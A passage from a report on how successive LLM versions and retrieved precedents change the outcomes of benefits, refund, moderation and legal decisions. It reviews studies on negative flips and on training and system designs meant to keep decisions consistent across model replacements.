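A model's answers can also shift for days at a time while its name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares several chatbots' daily answers and finds that Claude Opus 5 answered much more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), whose authors promote their own rule-based software, reports that GPT-5.4's errors on eligibility rules changed between months with no announced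 version change. Running the old model repeatedly on a single afternoon may therefore understate how much its decisions vary.

### How much successive versions differ

Losses vary widely with the update and the task. The table gives some of the results on both scales. Where a paper reports only one, the other figure is approximate.

| Update | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost, as % of all cases | Correct answers lost, as % of the old model's correct answers | Source |
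|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | about 2 | 2.6 | Sheng and Lu |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 12.2 | 29.3 | Sheng and Lu |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Relevance of documents | about +0.5 | 2.3 | about 5 | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Relevance of documents | about +15 | 6.7 | about 29 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Relevance of documents | about −21 | 28.0 | about 48 | Yu and colleagues |

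Sheng and Lu tested six updates of small models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the jump in ability was so large. In the other five, the new model failed between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, depending on the test. The highest figure came from a set of mathematics problems given to two versions of a Mistral model, although the newer version's accuracy on that set was 1.8 points higher overall.

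Yu and colleagues tested models on search queries and documents that people had already graded from 0 to 3 for relevance, and gave every model the same instructions. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost correct grades in 6.7 per cent of cases, and going back lost them in 21.8 per cent. The second figure is the share of cases that the upgrade had corrected, so the two versions differed in at least 28.5 per cent of cases. An office that returns to its old model after a bad launch will therefore undo the upgrade's corrections as well as its new errors.

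More detailed instructions did not reliably make the results more consistent. Yu and colleagues compared a single prompt that asks for a grade with a rubric that makes the model answer a fixed list of questions about each document before grading it. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the rubric cut the loss from 28.0 to 11.5 per cent of cases. But when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rubric raised the loss from 4.8 to 11.5 per cent.

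To find out why Gemini models lost correct grades between versions, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning. Under the single prompt, it attributed 31.3 per cent of the losses to giving one aspect of the document too much weight. Under the rubric, it attributed 18.3 per cent to sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the models being studied.

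Recent commercial models also differ on questions that call for judgement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two placed 33 per cent of about 300 proposals on different sides of the cut-off. Adjusting the scores for the extra strictness reduced this to 19 per cent. Such an adjustment corrects for a new version that marks all proposals down by a similar amount, but not for changes in how it ranks them.

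Zhang and Yang also tested three updates of open models, imagining an institution that selects the top 30 per cent of proposals. Each update changed between 37 and 59 per cent of the selection. Much of this was chance, because running the same version twice also changed the selection. Beyond the change from rerunning the same version, the update added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Google's Gemma. The new Mistral model gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score but wrote different reasons for each. Qwen became more lenient, so newer versions were not consistently harsher. Giving the Qwen and Gemma models identical extra facts barely narrowed the gap between versions, which suggests that the gap did not come mainly from differences in knowledge.

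### Why equally accurate models disagree

Two models can meet the same accuracy standard, like the one in Nevada's contract, and still err in different cases. For example, two yes-or-no models that are 90 and 91 per cent accurate may disagree on anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent of cases (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, 2024).

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well, and small chance differences in training determine which one the developer gets. For example, one lending model might give more weight to savings and another to length of employment. Both could be right equally often, but they would disagree about an applicant with a long-held job and no savings.

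Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how many predictions changed between versions of small neural networks, rather than language models, trained on income, credit and mortgage data. Retraining their standard networks with different random choices produced conflicting predictions for 2.1 to 5.3 per cent of people. Doubling the training data changed 4.2 to 5.8 per cent of predictions. Overall performance stayed almost the same in both cases.

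Language models from different developers can also perform equally well overall and still disagree on specific labels. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and asked them to label posts. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both scored 0.92 on F1 for telling safe posts from unsafe ones. F1 is a measure that falls with both missed violations and false alarms. The two models' agreement on specific labels was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

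Some of their disagreements came from applying different parts of the same policy. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. This comparison shows what might happen if an office changed supplier. It doesn't measure the effect of an update, because neither model is the successor of the other. Successive versions from one developer may agree more or less than these two did.

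### Predicting which decisions will get worse

Developers can train a successor to make fewer negative flips, but an office that rents its model has to detect them as they happen. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in the models' calculations. Some signs come from a single model, such as its confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. Others compare the two versions, such as how much the probability of the old model's answer drops under the new one.

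They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random case that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On their main set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. Low confidence was also usually enough on school mathematics, but on harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities from both versions more often improved the prediction. No sign worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely did better than using the best one alone.

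Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer explains this. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the model's confidence in it captures most of the risk, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line. A benefits decision resembles both, since it ends in "grant" or "refuse" but depends on a chain of reasons.

These scores assume that someone already knows which of the old model's answers were right. An office deciding a new claim wouldn't know this. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on the multiple-choice questions fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. A new model may also be unsure about a case that its predecessor got wrong, so low confidence alone doesn't show that a correct decision is at risk. The office might also be unable to calculate many of the signs, because they require access to a model's internal workings that commercial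 suppliers often withhold.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model. They used three combinations of update and task, and picked the warning signs after seeing the results:

| Update and task | Negative flips caught by comparing versions | Negative flips caught by low confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing versions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
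| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, programming | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 |

Choosing cases at random would have caught about 10 per cent of the flips. Only the Gemma trial produced a clear net gain, of about three programs out of 164. Sending a case back to the old model helps when that model was right, but does harm when the new one has corrected an error. The method also stops working once the supplier retires the old model.

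Watson-Daniels and colleagues used only retrained copies of the original network to predict which cases would change in an update. They identified 73 to 85 per cent of the cases that changed after a small addition of data, and 47 to 68 per cent of those that changed after a large one. An office that can't retrain its supplier's model could not use this method directly, but it could treat files on which the old model gives different answers from run to run as the most likely to change.

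### Evidence from legal and claims decisions

The Lemon comparison, the experiment closest to the benefits office's situation, found that two Claude versions disagreed on 11 per cent of 99 disputes. Because the sample is small, the rate for similar disputes could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19 per cent, and some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They made four variants by changing how sympathetic the defendant seemed and which outcome the precedent supported, and ran each one 25 times. GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent, and sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. Tests with many other models largely confirmed this. The general approach to a case may therefore stay the same when the model changes, but four variants of one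 appeal can't show how many individual decisions would change across thousands of claims.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests six models on insurance claims, but it changes the facts of a claim, not the model version. It does show that a count of changed outcomes can miss errors in the findings behind them. The researchers looked at pairs of claims where the change in facts should have altered at least one intermediate finding and the model got both payouts right. For some models, up to 68 per cent of these pairs contained a wrong finding.

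Most of the other experiments use questions with an answer key. Researchers can therefore count negative flips, but these questions leave out close cases like Marsh's, where neither answer is an error and only churn can be measured. The repeated-run and prediction experiments also use small open models, with about 7 to 9 billion weights. The GPT and Gemini results show that commercial models change too, but their losses range from 2.3 to 28.0 per cent of cases, too wide a range to forecast the effect of the next update.

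The share of decisions that change also depends on an institution's mix of cases. If most claims are clear-cut, a benefits office may see a much smaller share change than these experiments found. An appeals body receives more of the disputed claims, so the same replacement would probably change a larger share of its decisions.

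## Experiments on showing a model the earlier decisions

Most of the experiments on model updates gave each version the rules and a new case, but no earlier decisions. A benefits office could also show the new model how the office decided past claims. If the new model had seen Ruiz's file and the outcome, it might have granted Marsh's claim as well.

### From stored case to new decision

The office first builds a store of past cases, each with its facts, its outcome and preferably the reason. When Marsh applies, software searches the store for similar cases. A keyword search looks for shared words such as "night shift" and "childcare". Another method converts each file into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and picks the files whose numbers are closest to the new file's. The software then adds the best matches to the model's input, alongside the law and guidance, and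 the model decides.

With the past cases P included, the model now computes p(grant | I, R, P, F; θ), the probability of a grant given the instructions, rules, past cases and facts of the claim. An office that replaces its model can keep the same store of cases and the same method of searching it, and therefore the same P. But the new weights θ determine how much P affects the answer.

The search can also go wrong when two files share nearly every word but differ on a fact that may decide the case, such as whether the claimant asked for another shift.

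### A refund for hot water that runs out

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how past cases influence seven recent models. They changed the facts and the recorded outcomes of the past cases separately.

In their main example, an Airbnb guest staying five nights wants a refund because the shower has hot water for only about ten minutes at a time. The guest reported it on the first day with a video, and stayed. The host says the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy, which the researchers paraphrased, covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Shown no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs.

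The researchers then wrote near-copies of the request. Three were weaker: a shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests had used up the hot water by leaving a tap on for an hour, or they complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. Three were stronger: the host cancelled the day before check-in, there was no hot water at all in winter, or no running water.

| Past cases shown | Recorded outcome | Approvals in six runs |
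|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 |
| Three weaker requests | Denied | 0 |
| Three weaker requests | Approved | 6 |
| Three weaker requests | Not shown | 6 |
| Three stronger requests | Not shown | 0 |

DeepSeek's explanations changed too. They described the hot water problem as an amenity that did not work when it appeared beside the weaker requests, and as a minor inconvenience when it appeared beside the stronger ones.

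### The effect of recorded outcomes

For the full experiment, the researchers wrote 310 refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies, including those of Apple, eBay and the US tax authority. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one to three of four trial runs. Some were less borderline than the trial runs suggested, since only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25 and 75 per cent in 34 further runs.

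DeepSeek approved 51.5 per cent of the requests when it saw no past cases. With three near-copies beside each request, its approval rate depended on both their facts and their outcomes:

| Recorded outcome | Beside stronger requests | Beside weaker requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The researchers define the effect of the outcomes as the difference between the "approved" and "denied" rows, averaged over the two columns:

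L = ½ × [(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] = 39.1 percentage points

DeepSeek approved far more requests when only the recorded outcomes changed from denied to approved. Its decisions followed the recorded outcomes under all nine policies. In a separate test on invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

Instructions also helped only partly. A warning that past decisions might contain mistakes and that the written criteria take precedence lowered the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it to 29.1 points. An office can't assume that a model will ignore part of its input when told to.

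The other models varied widely. The researchers tested each with two sets of near-copies. Those in the original set could differ from the request on any point, while those in the "same-rule" set differed only on the criterion that made the request a close call. The table gives each effect in percentage points, and an asterisk marks effects the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Model | Outcomes, original set | Outcomes, same-rule set | Facts, original set | Facts, same-rule set |
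|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The small Claude and GPT models and the mid-sized Claude followed the recorded outcomes. The researchers found no positive effect in the largest model of either family, and Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes in the same-rule set.

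### The effect of the facts

The facts columns compare how often the models approved new requests when shown stronger past requests and when shown weaker ones, with no outcomes given. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past ones were stronger, by 13 to 41 points. Seeing past requests that called for approval therefore made the models less likely to approve new ones.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the stronger cases to find things the new request lacks, even if the rules don't require them. Or the stronger cases may make the model's standard higher, much as an average essay looks worse after three excellent ones. The results did not show which explanation was right.

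Correct precedents can therefore hurt an applicant with a reasonable claim. DeepSeek approved 40.0 per cent of requests when it saw them beside three stronger requests recorded as approved, compared with 51.5 per cent when it saw no past cases. If the benefits office showed its model three cases in which people had asked in writing for a day shift, been turned down, resigned and received benefit, Marsh, who never asked, might look weak beside them, although the guidance doesn't require anyone to ask.

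DeepSeek approved the most requests when it was also shown weaker ones recorded as approved. This fits Horty's result model, in which granting a weaker claim requires granting a stronger one. But showing DeepSeek the facts of the weaker requests without the decisions also increased approvals, so the pattern may come from contrast with the weaker requests rather than from reasoning about precedent.

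Three annotators also judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone. Without past cases, Sol's decisions matched their consensus 94.9 per cent of the time. When a keyword search supplied near-identical past cases with the correct outcomes, agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus. These results show that accurate precedents can move a capable model away from what people would decide. They don't prove that the models became worse, because the policies did not directly settle most of these requests.

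### Wrong outcomes in the case store

An office that stores its predecessor's decisions also stores the predecessor's mistakes. To test whether these would spread, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store, reversed every recorded outcome, and had a keyword search choose three for each request. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes. It still moved 15.6 points when the researchers removed each request's own near-copies, so that the search could only return cases written for other requests. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

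Reversing every outcome is an extreme test, because a real office would have a mixture of right and wrong decisions. In many offices, the search would also find few near-copies. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request, chosen at random under the same policy, the effect of outcomes fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which they could not distinguish from zero. Old mistakes are therefore most likely to spread where claims repeat the same facts, as Ruiz's and Marsh's do.

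The damage could grow if the office adds each new decision to the store. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this problem in AI agents that save records of completed tasks and consult them later. A bad record leads to a bad result, which then enters the memory and affects later tasks. One driving agent started with errors in its memory, and its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks even though it added no new records. This is another reason for a benefits office to store only reviewed decisions.

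### What happens when the model changes

In the same-rule set, changing the outcomes of the earlier decisions shown to the model from denied to approved raised GPT-6 Luna's approval rate by 36 percentage points but lowered the larger GPT-6.1 Sol's by 8. If a retailer that decides refunds with Luna moved to Sol and kept its store of past cases, the decisions that had kept Luna close to the retailer's practice might have no effect on Sol, or push it the other way. Supplying precedents is therefore not enough by itself to keep decisions consistent when the model is replaced.

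Individual precedents may affect a successor model even when their average effect is near zero. In the same-rule set, approved outcomes raised Opus's approval on 11 requests and lowered it on 20. An office that looked only at the average would miss these changes.

The researchers told every model to apply the written criteria to the verified facts and never said that past decisions were binding, so Opus and Sol made no mistake by giving the recorded outcomes little weight. If anything, DeepSeek departed from its instructions. An office that wants the successor to follow precedent would have to tell it so, and this experiment doesn't show whether Opus or Sol would then comply.

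The comparison also has limits as a guide to replacements. The researchers compared models of different sizes, not a model with its direct successor. They wrote the requests and past cases with an AI assistant, and chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek but may have been easier for other models. The effects could be smaller in an ordinary caseload with more clear-cut claims.

### Precedents compared with written rules

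*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) gave past decisions more authority. Software retrieved the 15 most similar past cases, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, separately marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The outcomes of the precedents then determined the decision, so the model could reject a past case as different, but it couldn't accept one and then decide the other way. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets similar stored cases vote on the outcome without a deciding model.

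Chen and Zhang compared this method with giving the model written guidelines. One task was to keep or remove comments in three communities on the discussion site Reddit, and the correct answer was whatever the community's moderators had done. The test therefore measured how well a new decider could reproduce the decisions of earlier ones, which is close to what an office needs from a successor. The other task was to match two groups' ratings of the toxicity of social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. People also did both tasks with each method. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the answers were with precedents than with guidelines. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

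| Task and group | GPT-4 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation, video games | +32.9 | +16.0 |
| Moderation, coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 |
| Moderation, personal conflicts | +10.6* | +3.3* |
| Toxicity, raters who had seen abuse but not been targeted | +23.6 | +16.7 |
| Toxicity, raters who had seen abuse and been targeted | +20.8 | +19.1 |

Precedents did better in four of the five groups, though some samples were small. For example, people judged only ten comments from the coronavirus community. The written guidelines were also the public ones, and moderators often rely on unwritten norms. Past decisions can convey some of those norms, so a benefits office with little guidance on "good cause" might gain more from precedents than one with a detailed manual.

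The binding step mattered, at least for people. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, participants' decisions were not significantly more accurate than with the guidelines when they saw the same past cases but could decide freely. In the community on personal conflicts, however, free use of the cases raised accuracy by 20 points. Chen and Zhang did not test free use with the model because the cases would not all fit in its input.

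If precedents were binding, a successor model could not ignore the outcome of a case it had accepted as relevant. But two models could still select different precedents from the same 15 cases. Marsh's new model might mark Ruiz's case as not applicable and follow a refusal, while the old one would have marked the refusal as not applicable and followed Ruiz's case. Chen and Zhang used only one language model, so they could not measure this.

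Newer models given a detailed policy may gain less from past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues gave 2026 models either Bluesky's full moderation policy or ten past decisions for each type of violation, plus ten harmless posts. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with past decisions. Labelling the full set of posts with past decisions instead of the policy cost 2.7 times as much for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6, because the models had to process far more material.

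These results don't directly contradict Chen and Zhang's, because Majumdar and colleagues used their own reading of the policy, not Bluesky's decisions, to score the models. In their judgment, about 16 per cent of the posts that Bluesky had moderated were safe, so some of the examples may have taught the models to make decisions that the researchers counted as errors. Precedents can help a model reproduce an institution's practice without making it follow the written rules more closely.

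The models did best when shown the most typical posts for each violation and much worse when shown the posts most similar to the new one. A search for earlier decisions relevant to Ruiz's case would select by similarity. When shown similar posts, the models labelled too many harmless posts as violations, often as rude. The selection may have contributed to this, because all the similar posts came from Bluesky's moderated content. An office should therefore check that its search can return both grants and refusals.

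### Precedent in simulated court cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran tested precedent more directly by giving GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal and replacing one precedent with another. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether someone who aids crimes is guilty only if the help was specifically directed towards them. One real ruling by the tribunal required such direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and another did not require it. The full documents were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment.

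GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98 per cent of runs when the precedent favoured doing so, and in about 76 per cent when the precedent favoured reversal. Precedent clearly affected its decisions, but had no significant effect on the 31 federal judges who had decided the same appeal. Upholding the conviction against the precedent was not a legal error, because the precedent was only persuasive. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail.

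A small change to the instructions could remove the effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, as real judges often do, its decisions no longer depended significantly on the precedent. But it still cited precedent in 89 per cent of its explanations, so an official who checked only whether the letters mentioned earlier cases would not have noticed the change.

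Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on six other models from 2025, the newest being Gemini 3 Pro, each at two temperature settings. Precedent moved decisions in the expected direction in 11 of the 12 tests. The exception was GPT-4.1 at the lower temperature, whose decisions moved against the precedent. Unlike GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and the higher-temperature GPT-4.1 also favoured sympathetic defendants. This may be because they were given the full documents, while GPT-4o was given only summaries that could have left out the sympathetic details.

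In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) varied the legal doctrine instead of a single precedent. A passenger was seriously injured in a friend's car, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which capped damages for pain and similar losses at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Two South Dakota precedents in the file suggested that this was the state where both people had lived.

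GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so in 52 per cent of their decisions. The other models ranged from 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout to 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota doctrine allows only one answer, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

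Two model versions may treat the same cases in the file differently. *Peters v. Peters*, a Hawaii decision, had applied the law of the place of the accident under a vaguer test. GPT-4o cited it in 6 of its 21 wrong decisions. In an explanation that Posner and Saran reproduce, GPT-5 distinguished *Peters* and followed the South Dakota precedents.

GPT-4o reached the expected result in 90 per cent of runs and made all its errors under South Dakota law. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people had lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. On this mix of cases, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would have changed about 60 per cent of decisions, and then replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would have changed 50 per cent. OpenAI released all three models within about 15 months.

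## Experiments on keeping decisions steady through a replacement

A new model can read an office's past decisions and still give them less weight than the old model did. Engineers have therefore tried training the new model to agree with the old one, giving the final decision to a component that stays the same when the language model changes, and restricting which stored decisions a new model may revise. All three methods have reduced unwanted changes in tests, but an office that rents its model can't use all of them.

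### Training the successor to agree with its predecessor

Developers train a model on examples with known answers, adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which rises when the model answers wrongly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, added a penalty for departing from the old model. In simplified form, the loss for one example is:

loss = ordinary loss + (α + β × c) × D

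D measures how far the new model's scores for the possible answers are from the old model's. The value of c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't, while α and β set the size of the penalty. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for the same distance is six times as large on an example the old model got right as on one it got wrong. Training therefore penalizes the new model much more for making new errors than for correcting old ones.

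The researchers trained the same type of image classifier twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and treated the second as the replacement for the first. They tried several penalties:

| Penalty for departing from the old model | Negative flips | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Only where the old model was right (α = 0, β = 1) | 5.25% | 31.52% |
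| The same everywhere (α = 1, β = 0) | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Six times as high where the old model was right (α = 1, β = 5) | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| 21 times as high where the old model was right (α = 1, β = 20) | 6.94% | 33.55% |

The best setting removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 percentage points. Penalising departures only where the old model was right reduced negative flips much less. Yan and colleagues think the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples, including those the old model got wrong, before it can reliably avoid negative flips. They also averaged the answers of 16 models, both before and after the update. This reduced negative flips to 1.70 per cent but requires running 16 models for every decision.

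Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mixed the two models' weights after training:

θ_mixed = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_new

If a weight is 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one, setting α to 0.25 gives 0.5. A developer can change α without retraining, for example after complaints about new errors. One test used a small language model that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. The old model had learned from 700 examples, and the update added 300 more. A model trained from scratch on all 1,000 was 86.2 per cent accurate, with 3.0 per cent negative flips. Continuing to train the old model instead reduced negative flips to 1.6 per cent, and mixing the weights reduced them to 0.8 per cent, with accuracy at 85.5 per cent. More than half of the total reduction came from continuing to train the old model.

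When Schumann and colleagues mixed the old model with one they had trained separately, accuracy dropped sharply for most mixtures. A successor that a supplier has trained from scratch would probably have the same problem. If its architecture is also different, the two models have no matching weights to average.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to larger language models. Developers often adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter (a small set of additional weights). When Llama 2 replaces Llama 1, they have to train a new adapter. MUSCLE then trains this adapter further, one word or piece of a word at a time. If the adapted model predicts the next piece correctly, the training pulls its probabilities towards those of the adapted Llama 2 before this further training, and if it predicts wrongly, towards those of the adapted Llama 1.

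On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, this reduced negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9 to 79.5 per cent, which tends to reduce negative flips anyway. But negative flips fell by 41 per cent while total errors fell by about 24 per cent, so better accuracy probably explains only part of the reduction.

MUSCLE copies the old model wherever the new one errs, even if the old one was wrong too. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, this reduced negative flips by 34 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the researchers copied the old model only where it had been right. Echterhoff and colleagues see some value in repeating old mistakes, because users may have learned to work around them. This makes sense for a writing assistant, but it doesn't help a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses that the old model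 would have made the same error.

MUSCLE helped most when the two models were about equally accurate. When Microsoft's Phi 2 replaced the weaker Phi 1.5, using MUSCLE raised negative flips on HellaSwag from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. It worked better on summaries of conversations in the same update, reducing the share of new summaries that scored lower than the old ones from 55 to 40 per cent.

Research on this problem has moved from photographs to short texts and then to generated text. Some recent work does not change how the new model is trained. For example, Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips, and CaseLaw, a moderation system from November 2026, keeps its policy outside the model.

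A customer who only calls a supplier's model can't use these training methods. Weight interpolation requires both sets of weights, and MUSCLE requires training the successor using both models' probabilities for every possible next piece of text. The customer has the old model's decisions, but these are a poor substitute for its probabilities or weights. Yan and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to the examples the old model had got right, without using its scores. Negative flips fell only from 6.4 to 5.7 per cent on ImageNet, and on a collection of nature photographs they rose from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent.

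An office that runs an open model on its own computers could use the methods if it has staff who can train models. It would first have to review the old decisions, because c depends on which of them were right, and decide which answer to keep in close cases like Ruiz's.

### Letting past cases vote

An office can also keep its decisions steady by not using the language model to make them. CaseLaw, a system that Lu and colleagues built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, decides on each new post by a vote among similar past cases. The researchers tested it on posts that may stir up hostility between men and women, which moderators rate as safe, low, medium or high risk.

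A model called NoteCap first turns the post into a structured description of its topic, main claim and manner of expression, with the most suspicious passages quoted word for word. A second model, the encoder, converts this description into an embedding, and software finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each case counts as a vote for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs from case to case and is higher where the risk is only implied. The post receives the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

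NoteCap was trained on 100,000 posts that people had annotated with these descriptions, not with risk ratings. Xiaohongshu then froze the weights of both models. To change the policy, moderators find the affected cases in the library and relabel them.

To test this, the researchers introduced exemptions, such as those for factual discussion of one individual and for legal information. These changed the correct labels for 10,000 of the study's 50,000 posts. The table shows precision (what share of the posts given a label should have it) and recall (what share of the posts that should have a label were given it), each averaged over the four risk levels.

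| System | Precision and recall before the change | Precision and recall after the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model that also sees retrieved cases | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |

CaseLaw adapted to the new policy almost without loss, because people had already applied the exemptions to the cases in its library. But this experiment tested a change of policy, and the benefits office has to replace its model under the same policy. CaseLaw is relevant to the office mainly because it makes such replacements less frequent. It is also very repeatable. When NoteCap wrote the descriptions, the five nearest cases for every post were the same in all five runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them, the five nearest cases changed between runs for 11.6 per cent of safe posts and 7.6 per cent of the others.

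Building the library takes the most work. Twenty senior moderators labelled the posts, and a tenth of the posts in each round had a second, blind review. The average F1 score rose from 64.0 per cent with 1,000 cases to 83.8 per cent with 40,000. At the full size, it fell to 69.3 per cent when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 per cent when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. A benefits office that grants most claims and sees the same few situations every week would therefore have to choose its cases carefully instead of storing them all.

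Voting is also a rather crude way to decide cases that need judgment. A nine-to-seven vote settles a case as firmly as a sixteen-to-none vote, although the narrow margin suggests a close case. An office could send cases with narrow votes to an official. The library records the reasons for past decisions, but only for auditors, and they don't affect the vote. Under Horty's reason model, an unpaid premium can justify treating a new claim differently from an otherwise identical precedent. In CaseLaw, it would matter only if it changed which cases are nearest or whether they are similar enough to count in the vote.

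### Letting fixed rules decide

When a law consists of precise conditions, an office can turn it into code. *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026) describes a system from the company Aethis in which a language model drafts formal rules from the law, each citing its source. Experts write test cases with expected outcomes, and the rules must pass them before being used. Ordinary deterministic software then applies the rules.

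One test uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C), but anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt (D). In logical form, an applicant meets the requirement if:

A or (B and not C) or D

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence fails A and B but meets D, so they qualify. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged this applicant incorrectly in two of three runs.

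Aethis compared its software with eight language models on 225 scenarios about UK citizenship, spacecraft crews and construction insurance, though not every model took every test. The software scored 100 per cent, but the rules Aethis had encoded in it also served as the answer key. If Aethis had misread the law, the software would have repeated the mistake and still scored 100 per cent. The paper's three authors all belong to Aethis, which has a commercial interest in the system. One of them, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional checked them.

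LegalBench, an outside benchmark, provides a better test. A language model extracted the facts from each of 949 cases, and the software applied the rules. This combination was right in 94.8 per cent of cases. Over all nine tasks, it did significantly better than each of three language models working alone, but on the six tasks that Aethis had picked at random, its advantage over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

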